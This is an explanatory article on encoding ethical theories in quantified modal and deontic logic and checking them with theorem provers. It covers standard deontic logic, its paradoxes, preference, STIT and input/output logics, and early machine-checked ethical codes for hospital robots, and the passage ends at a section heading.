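# Encoding ethical theories in quantified modal logic and checking them with theorem provers

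## What it means to write an ethical theory in logic

Machine ethics is the study of how to build autonomous systems that act within ethical limits. Some researchers in the field write ethical principles, and occasionally a whole ethical theory, as formulas in a formal logic, a language with exact rules of inference. They then use a theorem prover (a program that searches for a proof, or checks one) to work out what follows. Ordinary logic lacks operators for phrases like "it is obligatory that" and "the agent believes that", which are common in ethical principles. A modal logic adds such operators, and a quantified modal logic also has "for all" and "there exists". Philosophers have developed deontic logics, which deal with obligation, permission and prohibition, since the 1950s. Computer scientists began to run provers on ethical codes in the 2000s, and the work now extends to Kant's ethics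 and to language models that translate moral arguments into formulas.

### A robot nurse and a dose of morphine

Hospitals were a common example from early on. In *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) expected hospitals to use robots to give medication, carry out tests and perform surgery. In slides for a talk, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord (2006) asked how anyone could know in advance, through reasons in clear English, that such robots will behave ethically. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) describes a cancer patient who begs a robot nurse for more morphine when the supervising doctor is not available to approve it.

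Suppose the robot may give the dose only once it has a proof that giving it is permissible. That check draws on an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, and on principles that fall under the theory. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, treat a theory as broader and more fundamental than a principle, which is a single declarative statement. Their example is the principle that one ought always to act with the intention to maximise utility for everyone, which belongs to utilitarianism. One can write a principle as a formula. A theory usually takes more than that, since it also includes some account of what is good and whose good counts, and whoever formalises it has to decide how much of this to write down.

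The hospital's principle might be that nobody gets a dose without a doctor's approval. The facts of the case might be that Ana is asking for a dose and no doctor has approved it. The logic determines which conclusions follow from the principle and the facts. The prover searches for a derivation, and the verdict is the formula at the end of it. The principle and the facts are unproved premises, so if one of them is wrong, the verdict may be wrong even though the proof is valid.

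### Obligation as truth in all ideal worlds

Most deontic logics explain obligation in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be. A model consists of a set of worlds, a relation that specifies which worlds are accessible from which, and an interpretation that specifies which basic sentences are true at each world. The basic modal operator is the box, □. The formula □A is true at a world when A is true at every world accessible from it. The diamond formula, ◇A, is true at a world when A is true at one or more accessible worlds.

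What "accessible" means depends on the subject. In a logic of knowledge, the accessible worlds are those compatible with what the agent knows. In deontic logic they are the ideal worlds, which the textbook *Logic 2* describes as worlds where everything that happens conforms to the norms. Deontic logicians write O for the box and P for the diamond:

O A is true at w if and only if A is true at every world that is ideal from the standpoint of w.

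P A is true at w if and only if A is true at some world that is ideal from the standpoint of w.

"A is forbidden" is written O¬A, and "A is permitted", or P A, is written ¬O¬A, because permission is the absence of a prohibition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces this scheme back as far as Ockham. The formula O A → A is not valid, because people violate their obligations and the actual world need not be ideal. Logicians normally require that every world have at least one ideal world accessible from it, which makes O A → P A valid. The resulting system is called standard deontic logic, or SDL.

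The operator O is really a "for all" that ranges over worlds. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, write it out that way in a mostly first-order language, where "situations" play the part of worlds:

Oblg(φ, s) = ∀s′ (O(s′, s) → φ[s′])

Here O(s′, s) means that s′ is deontically accessible from s. In the running example, an agent who unlocks a door becomes obliged to get it locked again, which means that "locked" holds in every situation deontically accessible from the one that follows the unlocking.

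The definition needs correcting because someone who walks past a drowning baby ought to rescue it, yet in many faultless worlds the baby never fell in. *Logic 2* therefore restricts the accessible worlds to those that share the relevant circumstances of the actual one. If those circumstances include a wrong, so that none of the remaining worlds is ideal, the best of them are used instead. SDL also has well-known paradoxes, serious enough that *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* proposes replacing ideal worlds with a preference relation. SDL is still the most studied deontic logic and the one to which others are usually compared.

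### A duty to each patient, or a duty about all of them

The quantifiers are ∀x, "for every x", and ∃x, "there is an x such that". Once a language has both quantifiers and O, their order matters. Take a robot on a ward whose patients can call for help, and compare these formulas:

Per-patient duty: ∀x (Asks(x) → O Answered(x))

Ward rule: O ∀x (Asks(x) → Answered(x))

The per-patient duty means that for every patient who asks, it is obligatory to answer that patient. The ward rule means that it is obligatory that every patient who asks gets an answer. In English they sound like the same instruction. A model with two patients and two worlds separates them, where v is the only world accessible from w and also from v itself:

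| World | Who asks | Who gets an answer |
|---|---|---|
| w, the actual ward | Ana | nobody |
| v, the ideal world | Ben | Ben |

The ward rule is true at w because Ben is the only patient who asks in v, the one ideal world, and he gets an answer there. The per-patient duty is false at w because Ana asks in w, so the duty requires O Answered(Ana), which is false because she gets no answer in v. If v is changed so that Ben asks and only Ana gets an answer, the per-patient duty becomes true at w and the ward rule becomes false, so neither formula implies the other.

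The philosopher James Forrester built an argument on this gap. He thought that if Jane ought to help all the children on a list, and Tomas is on the list, it does not follow that Jane ought to help Tomas, because the list might have different names on it in the ideal worlds. *Simple Quantified Deontic Logic* (2023) replies with a device borrowed from the logician Lou Goble, which fixes the list by what it picks out in the actual world, so that Tomas is on it in every world. Similarly, the ward rule yields a duty to Ana if every accessible world must agree with the actual one about which patients exist and who is asking, just as it must agree that the baby is in the water. But a programmer has to write that condition into the formalisation, because the ward rule alone does not imply that the robot ought to answer the patient in front of it.

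The order of the quantifier and the obligation operator O also matters for promises. In a 2013 handbook survey of deontic logic, Hilpinen and McNamara write the general duty to keep promises with the quantifier outside: for every promise, it is obligatory that some act fulfil it. They report Jaakko Hintikka's suggestion that the version with O outside, "it is obligatory that, for every promise, some act fulfil it", can represent a prima facie commitment, which other duties may override.

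The ward held the same two patients at both worlds, which makes it a model with a fixed domain. In a model with varying domains, each world has its own population. The choice affects the Barcan formula, named after the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus: ∀x O G(x) → O ∀x G(x). Let G(x) mean that x has clean water, and suppose everyone alive ought to have it. With a fixed domain, it follows that it ought to be the case that everyone has clean water, since the people in the ideal worlds are exactly the people here. With varying domains it does not follow, because the ideal worlds may contain children who do not exist yet, and a duty to each living person does not cover them. *Logic 2* shows that the Barcan formula holds exactly when everyone at the accessible worlds also exists at the original one, and that its converse holds exactly when everyone at the original world also exists at the accessible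 ones. Calardo, in a doctoral thesis on deontic logic, finds the converse less controversial and the Barcan formula potentially "highly problematic", though useful for exposing conflicts, since "everyone ought to do this" and "it ought to be that someone does not" contradict each other only if the formula is assumed. *Simple Quantified Deontic Logic* defends fixed domains on the grounds that the worlds relevant to duty contain only actual people. On this view, duties to people in the distant future exist only in a figurative sense, which seems too large a moral claim to accept for the sake of a simpler logic.

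### Proof, countermodel and consistency

The hospital's morphine rule, as a formula, is

∀x (¬Approved(x) → O ¬Dose(x))

If we add the fact ¬Approved(Ana) and put Ana in place of x, we can apply the rule that derives B from "if A then B" and A. The result is O ¬Dose(Ana), which means the dose is forbidden. These steps form a complete proof, which is a finite sequence of formulas, each either a premise or the result of applying an inference rule to earlier ones, ending with the conclusion. Govindarajulu and colleagues require that a reasoner for ethical matters present its reasoning in a form that people can verify and understand, and a list of steps like this is at least a starting point.

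If the robot has no information about whether a doctor approved, the prohibition no longer follows. We can show this with a countermodel, a model in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. In this one, a doctor has approved in the actual world, and Ana gets the dose in the only ideal world. P Dose(Ana) does not follow either, because in a second countermodel no doctor has approved and Ana gets no dose in the ideal world. So a robot that acts unless it can prove a prohibition may give the morphine, while one that acts only if it can prove permission will not. Learning that a doctor had approved would not let the second robot prove permission, because the rule states when doses are forbidden but not when they are allowed.

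Premises can also contradict each other. Suppose the hospital adds a rule that patients in severe pain ought to get a dose, Ana is in severe pain, and again no doctor has approved. The prover can now derive both O Dose(Ana) and O ¬Dose(Ana), which SDL rules out because no ideal world could satisfy both. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the prover could derive that any act is permissible, including both giving the dose and withholding it. A set of premises is consistent when no contradiction follows from it, and finding one model in which all the premises are true proves that they are consistent. Programs called model finders search for such models and for countermodels.

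Proofs and models need to match if either is to be trustworthy. A proof system is sound when everything it proves is valid, meaning true at every world of every model of the relevant kind, and complete when it proves everything that is valid. *Logic 2* gives a sound and complete system for fixed domains with no restriction on accessibility: the rules of ordinary quantified logic, the rules for the box, the Barcan formula, and an axiom that distinct individuals are necessarily distinct. But completeness is easy to lose. For example, the textbook mentions that the usual axioms for the logic S4.2 are complete without quantifiers but incomplete when added to the fixed-domain system.

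Even a sound and complete proof system does not guarantee an answer. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "for all" and "there exists", is undecidable, which means that no program can determine, for every formula, whether it is valid. A program that works systematically through all possible proofs will eventually reach any proof that exists. If there is none, it may run forever, and the user has no general way to tell a long search from an endless one. Quantified modal logics of the kind described here contain first-order logic, so they are undecidable too. A model finder helps when a small countermodel exists, but some sets of premises are true only in infinite models. Suppose that every nurse answers to some nurse, that whoever answers to a nurse also answers to everyone that nurse answers to, and that no nurse answers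 to themselves. These premises are consistent, but no finite staff satisfies them all. A model finder that tries one nurse, then two, then three never succeeds, and a prover that looks for a contradiction never finds one, so a robot that has to wait for a result from either could wait indefinitely.

### Why sentence letters are not enough

Propositional logic, which has letters for whole sentences and no quantifiers, avoids this trouble, and so does propositional SDL. In both, a program can always settle whether a formula is valid. If a ward has a known list of patients and acts, an engineer can do without quantifiers by giving each combination its own letter, such as p for "Ana gets an answer" and q for "Ben gets an answer". But the letters don't show that p and q concern the same kind of act, and a rule written in them does not cover a patient who arrives tomorrow.

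Comparisons between acts suffer more. A simple utilitarian principle might be that an available act is permissible if no available alternative has a better outcome. With u(a) for the value of the outcome of act a, it reads:

∀a ((Available(a) ∧ ∀b (Available(b) → u(b) ≤ u(a))) → P Done(a))

The formula quantifies over acts twice, once for the candidate act and once for its alternatives, and compares numbers assigned to their outcomes. Govindarajulu and colleagues list quantifiers among the requirements for a logic of ethics so that it can compare actions and order them by their consequences.

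Principles about persons need quantifiers too. Hilpinen and McNamara describe an overloaded lifeboat that someone must leave if anyone is to survive. It is obligatory that someone leave, O ∃x Leaves(x), but it doesn't follow that some particular person is obliged to leave, ∃x O Leaves(x). If a particular person were already obliged to leave, the passengers would have no reason to draw straws. Their other example is a restaurant with forty seats. Everyone is permitted to have dinner there, ∀x P Dines(x), but it is not permissible that everyone does, so P ∀x Dines(x) is false. Propositional logic can represent this only by using a separate letter for each diner. Hilpinen and McNamara call the usual restriction of deontic logic to propositional logic a serious and unnecessary limitation. It seems serious, but it is harder to call unnecessary when an engineer needs the program to terminate.

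## Logics of obligation before machine ethics, 1951 to 2004

The Finnish philosopher von Wright recalls in *Deontic Logic and the Theory of Conditions* that modern deontic logic grew out of modal logic after people noticed that "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden" are related to one another much as "necessary", "possible" and "impossible" are. Ernst Mally had made one earlier attempt, a formal system published in 1926, but Karl Menger showed that in this system A ought to be the case exactly when A is the case, which makes "ought" redundant.

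Von Wright's *Deontic Logic* (1951) applies deontic words such as "permitted" and "obligatory" to types of act, such as theft, rather than to particular thefts. Permission is the only undefined notion, so an act is defined as forbidden if it is not permitted, and as obligatory if its negation is forbidden. One principle is that doing one act or another is permitted if and only if at least one of the two is permitted, as with speaking loudly or smoking in a reading room. Another, the Principle of Permission, is that any act is permitted or its negation is. Von Wright defended it by appeal to ordinary language, in which nobody would call the same act both obligatory and forbidden. He could find no such argument to settle whether a tautologous act, such as smoking or not smoking, is obligatory, so he left that open.

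### Standard deontic logic

Later logicians attached O to whole sentences instead of names of acts, and the "standard" systems, with their formal semantics, date from the 1960s in Hilpinen and McNamara's survey. SDL, one of these, consists of propositional logic with two axioms and a rule:

K: O(A → B) → (O A → O B)

D: O A → ¬O¬A

Necessitation: if A is a theorem, so is O A

As before, P A is short for ¬O¬A, and O¬A means that A is forbidden.

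Under axiom K, if a conditional and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent. For example, if it ought to be that a nurse who gives a drug records it, and the nurse ought to give the drug, then the nurse ought to record it. Axiom D is von Wright's Principle of Permission in new notation. The rule of necessitation, which he declined to adopt, makes every tautology obligatory. "Nothing is obligatory" therefore becomes a contradiction, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it seems to have been true before rational agents existed. Most logicians tolerate this because the rule makes SDL a normal modal logic, a kind whose mathematics they know well.

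Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently found that the obligation operator O needs no axioms of its own. If d means that all normative demands are met, O A can be defined as □(d → A), "necessarily, if all demands are met, then A". Every theorem of standard deontic logic (SDL) then follows from the basic axioms for □ and the assumption that d is possible. The definition does little to explain what obligation is, since d already contains the idea of a demand.

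### Mail the letter or burn it

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published his paradox in 1941 as a problem for the logic of imperatives, and it applies unchanged to SDL. Let m be "the letter is mailed" and b be "the letter is burned".

1. m → (m ∨ b) (tautology)
2. O(m → (m ∨ b)) (necessitation, from 1)
3. O(m → (m ∨ b)) → (O m → O(m ∨ b)) (axiom K)
4. O m → O(m ∨ b) (from 2 and 3)
5. O m (premise)
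6. O(m ∨ b) (from 4 and 5)

So whoever ought to mail the letter ought to mail it or burn it, and can meet that second obligation by burning it. Steps 1 to 4 work for any theorem of the form A → B, so whatever follows logically from something obligatory is itself obligatory. This rule, called inheritance, also produces the Good Samaritan paradox. If Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed, then it ought to be that Smith has been robbed and Jones helps him. By inheritance, it ought to be that Smith has been robbed.

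Some logicians think Ross's conclusion is true and merely a strange thing to say, because a speaker who knows that the letter should be mailed has no reason to mention burning. In their favour, SDL never yields permission to burn the letter. If someone mails it in every ideal world, then someone mails or burns it in every ideal world, even if no one burns it in any of them. But "you may work or relax" normally gives permission for each. Von Wright's *Deontic Logics* warns against adding this inference to the standard systems. There, O m implies P m, which implies P(m ∨ b). If P(m ∨ b) implied P b, any obligation would make everything permissible.

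Others, including Frank Jackson and Lou Goble, give up inheritance. But people rely on it all the time, as when they conclude from a duty to send a letter and an invoice that they ought to send the invoice. Keeping inheritance seems tolerable for a person, who will ignore its silly consequences, but a program that counted the obligations it had met could count burning the letter as meeting one.

### Chisholm's neighbours

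In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a harder case. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he stays at home, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He stays at home. The first four lines below are the obvious translation into SDL, where g stands for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them".

1. O g
2. O(g → t)
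3. ¬g → O¬t
4. ¬g
5. O g → O t (axiom K, from 2)
6. O t (from 1 and 5)
7. O¬t (from 3 and 4)
8. ¬O¬t (axiom D, from 6)

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, although the story is consistent. Line 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies because Jones has violated another obligation. Such obligations are common. For example, people who break promises ought to apologise, and borrowers who keep books too long ought to pay the fine.

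Translating lines 2 and 3 in the same form doesn't help, because Chisholm's story contains four separate pieces of information and either way of matching the lines leaves only three. If line 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from line 1 by inheritance, and so does O(¬g → t). If line 2 becomes g → O t, it follows from line 4, since a conditional with a false "if" part is true.

Dropping axiom D does not help, because lines 6 and 7 still follow. Together they yield O(t ∧ ¬t), from which inheritance makes everything obligatory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes a further result, the "pragmatic oddity", in which someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend has a duty to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

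The derivation uses two kinds of inference. Deontic detachment goes from "A is obligatory" and "B is obligatory, given A" to "B is obligatory", and produces line 6. Factual detachment goes from "A is true" and the same conditional to "B is obligatory", and produces line 7. Because using both leads to the contradiction, logicians mostly accepted only one. Factual detachment sounds more practical, but it has an implausible result in James Forrester's case of the gentle murder (1984). If Doe is going to kill his mother, he ought to kill her gently. By factual detachment, the fact that he will kill her gives him a duty to kill her gently, even though he could still refrain from killing her.

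### Ranking the worlds

Supporters of deontic detachment replaced O with a two-place operator, O(A/B), which means that A is obligatory given B. Von Wright believed that his 1956 note contained the first dyadic system. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) traces the usual semantics to Bengt Hansson (1969) and David Lewis (1973). SDL sorts worlds only into ideal and non-ideal, so it cannot distinguish a bad world from a worse one. *Dyadic obligations* (2024) explains that Hansson, Lewis and Bas van Fraassen thought contrary-to-duty cases required a ranking of worlds.

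Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, give the definitions for system E, the dyadic logic of Lennart Åqvist. A preference model has a set of worlds, a relation ≽, where s ≽ t means that s is at least as good as t, and an assignment of basic sentences to worlds. Write ‖B‖ for the set of worlds where B is true. Then:

opt(‖B‖) = the worlds s in ‖B‖ such that s ≽ t for every t in ‖B‖

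O(A/B) is true if and only if opt(‖B‖) ⊆ ‖A‖

In words, A is obligatory given B when all the best B-worlds are A-worlds. Plain O A is short for O(A/⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology, so it concerns the best worlds of all. For Jones, four worlds are enough:

| Rank | What Jones does |
|---|---|
| 1, best | goes and tells them |
| 2 | goes without telling them |
| 3 | stays at home and says nothing |
| 4, worst | stays at home after telling them he is coming |

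The best world is one where he goes, so O(g/⊤) is true. The better of the two worlds where he goes is the one where he tells them, so O(t/g) is true. The better of the two where he stays at home is the one where he says nothing, so O(¬t/¬g) is true. If the actual world is the one ranked 3, ¬g is also true, so the four sentences are consistent. They are also independent. For example, swapping the worlds ranked 3 and 4 makes O(¬t/¬g) false and leaves the rest true.

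The model still makes O t true, since Jones tells his neighbours in the best world, and O¬t does not follow from the fact that he is at home. This is a problem if Jones is deciding whether to phone them. A common remedy is to allow factual detachment only when the condition is settled, so that O A follows from □B and O(A/B). In system E, □¬g means that Jones stays at home in every world of the model. In the best of those worlds he says nothing, so O¬t is true, which is the right advice. But O g is now false, so the formulas no longer record that he failed in a duty.

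Whether O(A/B) is true also depends on how "best" is defined. If every B-world has a better one, opt(‖B‖) is empty and O(A/B) is true for every A, so one has to assume that best worlds exist or change the definition. Some logicians count a world as best if it is maximal, meaning that no other B-world is strictly better. If the only two B-worlds are incomparable, both are maximal, but neither is optimal because neither is at least as good as the other.

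### Ideal and actual obligation

José Carmo and Andrew Jones, in papers from 1997 onwards, tried to keep both the violated duty and the advice about what to do next. In the version that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, there are two kinds of necessity. □ₐA means that A is fixed given what the agents have decided to do, and □ₚA that A would be fixed whatever they decided. Each has a matching possibility operator, ◇ₐ and ◇ₚ, and each comes with its own version of factual detachment:

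O(B/A) ∧ □ₐA ∧ ◇ₐB ∧ ◇ₐ¬B → OₐB

O(B/A) ∧ □ₚA ∧ ◇ₚB ∧ ◇ₚ¬B → OᵢB

OₐB means that B is actually obligatory, and OᵢB that it is ideally obligatory. The possibility conditions restrict both operators to things that could still happen or not happen. Suppose Jones has firmly decided to stay at home, so □ₐ¬g is true, though he could have decided otherwise and could still phone or not phone. Then Oᵢ(g ∧ t) follows, meaning that ideally he ought to go and tell them, and so does Oₐ¬t, meaning that as things are he ought not to tell them. These obligations don't contradict each other because the operators differ. The formula Oᵢg ∧ ¬g expresses that Jones violates his ideal obligation to go.

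The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and asks which of the two obligations should guide action, since Jones cannot satisfy both. The natural answer is the actual obligation, but that would let Jones escape his duty to go by deciding to violate it. Once he has decided not to go, ◇ₐg is false, and the rule can no longer give him an actual duty to go. This problem is much like the gentle murder.

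There is also a technical problem. Carmo and Jones specify, for each context (a set of worlds), which propositions are obligatory in it, and they place conditions on how obligations carry over between contexts. Kjos-Hanssen (2017), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, needs three of these conditions:

- Equivalence: if two propositions are true in the same worlds of a context, then one is obligatory there if and only if the other is.
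- Widening: if Y is obligatory in a context X and true only within it, then "Y, or else not X" is obligatory in any larger context.
- Narrowing: what is obligatory in a context stays obligatory in any smaller context where it is still possible.

Each looks harmless. Let r be an unrelated proposition, such as "Jones paints his roof red", and suppose all four combinations of g and r are possible.

1. g is obligatory in the context of all worlds (premise).
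2. g is obligatory in the context g ∨ ¬r (narrowing).
3. g ∨ r is obligatory in the context of all worlds (widening).
4. g ∨ r is obligatory in the context ¬g (narrowing).
5. r is obligatory in the context ¬g (equivalence, because where g is false, g ∨ r is true exactly when r is).

If "if p, then q ought to be done" is formalised as O(p → q), then "Jones ought to help his neighbours" implies that if he doesn't help them, he ought to paint his roof red. The same inference works for any other act, so it also follows that if Jones stays at home instead of helping, he ought to tell his neighbours he is coming and ought not to tell them, which is the conflict in Chisholm's problem.

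Kjos-Hanssen had found an earlier form of the argument in a 1996 term paper, with Jones as his adviser. Carmo and Jones replied in 2002 by weakening a fourth condition, but the argument above doesn't use that one. They revised the system again in 2022, and Kjos-Hanssen's *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) derives a milder absurdity from the conditions that remain. Suppose an exam has grades A, B, C, D and F. Given A or B, the grade ought to be A, and given C or D, it ought to be C. "A or C" is equivalent to A in the first context and to C in the second, so it is obligatory in both. Another condition then makes it obligatory in their union. It stays obligatory when the context is narrowed to rule out A, where it amounts to C. The system therefore implies that a student who can't get an A ought to get a C, even though a B is available.

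The same paper classifies the finite models of the strongest 1997 system. Every model has exactly one forbidden world, and the only duty is to avoid it, except in models with no obligations or with obligations only to what is true throughout the context. These models cannot represent degrees of wrongdoing, which contrary-to-duty reasoning needs. Kjos-Hanssen checked these results in the proof assistant Lean, so the dispute can only be about which condition to give up. Narrowing is the obvious candidate. Preference models do not satisfy it in general. If the grades are ranked in the usual order, B is the best remaining grade once A is ruled out, and "A or C" is no longer obligatory. Kjos-Hanssen's 2017 repair is similar, and relaxes the standard of what is ideal only when the context excludes every world that met it.

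### Are norms true or false?

All the logics so far assign truth values to sentences about obligation. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen had already questioned this in the 1930s. A command such as "Keep your promises" seems to be neither true nor false. An argument is valid when the truth of its premises guarantees the truth of its conclusion, so a command apparently cannot be part of one. Yet if you must keep your promises, and you promised to visit Ana, it seems to follow that you must visit Ana. This conflict is called Jørgensen's dilemma. Von Wright took it seriously, and in 1957 he reproached himself for treating norms as true or false in his 1951 paper.

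The most common reply distinguishes a norm from a proposition about a norm. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an official who tells a driver "You may park here for one hour" creates a permission, while a passer-by who uses the same words reports one. The report is true or false, and deontic logic can be the logic of such reports. Some philosophers add that the official's words are also true, because uttering them makes them so. The distinction still leaves much unexplained, such as whether a town's regulations that require p and also require q thereby require p ∧ q. The answer presumably depends on the regulations and how they work together, but a set of ideal worlds does not include the regulations.

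One can also deny that logic applies only to statements that are true or false. Ross (1968), in *Directives and Norms*, held that deontic logic is possible even though norms have no truth value. David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced a worked-out system of this kind, input/output logic, in 2000. According to *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017), they considered it meaningless to call a norm true or false, and objected that most deontic logics still treat norms as ordinary statements by applying "and", "or" and "not" to them.

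### Norms as rules

In input/output logic, a norm is a pair (a, x), read as "if a, then x is required", and a code is a set G of such pairs. The input is a set of facts and the output is a set of obligations. The simplest operation derives all logical consequences of the facts, collects x for every pair (a, x) in G whose a is among those consequences, and outputs everything that follows logically from the collected x's. Makinson and van der Torre defined eight operations, some of which reuse outputs as inputs.

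Jones's code is (⊤, g), (g, t), (¬g, ¬t), and the input is ¬g. The simplest operation outputs g and ¬t, so Jones ought to go without telling anyone. An operation that reuses outputs as inputs does worse, because g triggers the second norm and the output then contains both t and ¬t. There is a constrained version for such cases, and *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) describes it as guaranteeing output consistent with chosen constraints. If the output must be consistent with ¬g, the norm (⊤, g) is set aside and the other two give ¬t. With no facts as input, all three norms stay and the output is g and t. Learning a new fact can therefore remove an obligation as well as add one, whereas adding a premise to an ordinary proof never removes a conclusion.

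Keeping the norms explicit also distinguishes codes that have the same ideal worlds. For example, a code with the two norms "go" and "tell them" has the same ideal worlds as a code with the single norm "go and tell them". But if going becomes impossible, the first code still requires Jones to tell them, and the second requires nothing. This seems a good reason to prefer rules to worlds when the question is what a particular statute or hospital policy requires. Keeping the norms explicit doesn't remove the old problem that a duty to mail the letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it, because the last step of the operation takes all logical consequences.

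John Horty, who also devised a logic of agency, treats reasons as defaults, rules that apply unless something defeats them. He builds on Raymond Reiter's default logic, and Jörg Hansen's logic of prioritised conditional obligations belongs to the same family. If someone has promised to meet a friend for lunch and their child starts choking, the promise is a reason to go to lunch, but the choking is a stronger reason to go to hospital and defeats it. SDL cannot represent this conflict because it rules out conflicting obligations. Logics that rank possible worlds can come close to representing it. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) adds a second ranking, by how normal the worlds are, and compares only the most normal ones, so a rare emergency does not cancel the general duty to keep lunch appointments.

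Input/output logic has difficulty with obligations that appear inside other sentences. It treats an obligation as the output of a procedure, so it is unclear how to put one under "it is believed that" or "it is permissible that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example sentence that people believe murder is wrong and sometimes commit it. In a modal logic, one can write a belief operator in front of the obligation operator O.

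## The first machine-checked ethical codes, 2005 to 2015

Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello, the group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute behind the hospital robots, wanted a deontic logic that could express who does what. They proposed that a robot perform an action only if there is a proof that the action is permissible in a deontic logic that people have selected.

### Acting only on a proof

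In Bringsjord and colleagues' method, human overseers first choose an ethical code and formalise it. They then add formulas with no ethical content. Some are general truths, for example that "later than" is transitive, and others describe the robot's surroundings, such as the hospital's floor plan. The robot searches for proofs using both the code and these formulas. It should take only permissible actions and perform every obligatory one, except where obligations tie or conflict. If the prover reaches no verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour while people work out the answer with an interactive proof system. Suspension can itself cause harm, for example by delaying pain medication while the robot waits for a verdict on whether to give it.

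Bringsjord and colleagues preferred this to "sub-symbolic" approaches, which represent ethical concepts as numbers rather than sentences. Ethicists state their theories in sentences and defend them by argument, so a logic can stay close to what they write. The other main reason was trust. A robot that has behaved well in every test may still behave badly in the next case, whereas a proof covers every case in which its premises are true. But those premises include facts about the ward, and engineers normally test a robot's sensors to find out whether they detect such facts correctly.

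People also have to be able to read the proofs, so the group chose natural deduction over resolution, which is common in automatic provers but produces output few people can follow. In natural deduction, one makes an assumption, derives something from it and then discharges the assumption, much as mathematicians do on paper.

### What an agent ought to see to

SDL cannot represent agents, so it can express that Ana's dose ought to be withheld, but not who ought to withhold it. The group therefore used a logic by John Horty from the STIT family, short for "seeing to it that". A model represents one moment of choice. Its worlds are the ways things could turn out, and each agent's available choices divide the worlds into groups. The formula [i]A, "agent i sees to it that A", is true when A holds in every world compatible with the choice i makes. □A now means that A is settled, that is, true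 whatever anyone chooses.

Horty (2001), in *Agency and deontic logic*, argued that what an agent ought to do is not the same as what it ought to be that the agent does. Suppose a surgical robot can operate now or wait, while a second robot can fetch blood or stay where it is. The numbers are the values of the outcomes:

| | Second robot fetches blood | Second robot stays |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot operates | 10 | 0 |
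| Surgical robot waits | 5 | 5 |

The surgical robot operates in the best world, so if the ideal worlds are the best ones, it ought to be that the robot operates. But the robot can't control whether the blood arrives, and operating without blood is the worst thing it could do. Horty treats this like a decision under uncertainty and compares an agent's choices separately for each thing the others might do. Operating is better if the blood arrives and waiting is better if it doesn't, so the surgical robot has no duty to do either. The second robot ought to fetch the blood, because this is better if the surgical robot operates and no worse if it waits.

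Van Berkel and Lyon (2019), in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*, give the definition in full. One choice weakly dominates another if, for each combination of the other agents' choices, all its outcomes are at least as good as all those of the other. It strictly dominates if the reverse does not also hold. Then ⊗ᵢA, "agent i ought to see to it that A", is true if, for every choice that does not guarantee A, there is another choice that

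- strictly dominates it,
- guarantees A, and
- is weakly dominated only by choices that also guarantee A.

The last condition matters when there is no best choice. In an example from Murakami's *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel* (2007), an agent can pick any natural number, and higher numbers are better. The agent ought to pick a number greater than 2, because every such number is better than the rest. It has no duty to pick an even number, because for any even number there is a higher odd one.

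Yuko Murakami had supplied axioms for the logic in 2004. Besides axiom K for ⊗ and the usual axioms for □ and [i], the main ones are as follows, with independence written for two agents:

Independence: ◇[1]A ∧ ◇[2]B → ◇([1]A ∧ [2]B)

Settled truths: □A → ([i]A ∧ ⊗ᵢA)

Ought implies can: ⊗ᵢA → ◇[i]A

Fixed duties: ◇⊗ᵢA → □⊗ᵢA

Shared choices: □([i]A → [i]B) → (⊗ᵢA → ⊗ᵢB)

Independence means that no agent can block another's choice. Fixed duties means that an agent's obligations at a moment do not depend on what anyone then chooses. The axiom for settled truths oddly implies that if today is Tuesday, every agent ought to see to it that today is Tuesday. Ross's paradox also remains, because ⊗ still carries over from A to anything that follows logically from A. The "ought implies can" axiom is only one way to make that slogan precise, and van Berkel and Lyon (2026) formalise ten.

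Murakami showed that the axioms are complete and that the logic is decidable. The proof shows that every consistent formula has a finite model in which all outcomes are worth 0 or 1, so no formula can force a model to have three grades of outcome. Van Berkel and Lyon replaced the numbers with models that only mark some choices as ideal, and the same formulas remained valid, so the logic is less utilitarian than Horty's definition suggests.

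### Mechanising the proofs

In 2005, Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello encoded a natural deduction system for Horty's logic in Athena, a proof system that Arkoudas had developed. They encoded the rules of inference rather than the possible worlds. Bringsjord and colleagues also explain how to reproduce the reasoning with any ordinary first-order prover. The operators become functions, so that o(r1, n(term)) names the sentence "robot 1 ought to see to it that life support is not terminated". A predicate T, for "is a theorem", then applies to such names. The prover needs no built-in notion of obligation because it only manipulates names according to written rules.

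This first system could verify a proof, but it had no search procedure that was guaranteed to stop. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, add that it did not generate explicit proofs by itself and could not explain a failed search. Their algorithm, nearly two decades later, takes any formula of the logic and returns a proof or a countermodel. Murakami's decidability result had already shown that such a procedure must exist, but finding a usable one took longer.

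### Two robots in intensive care

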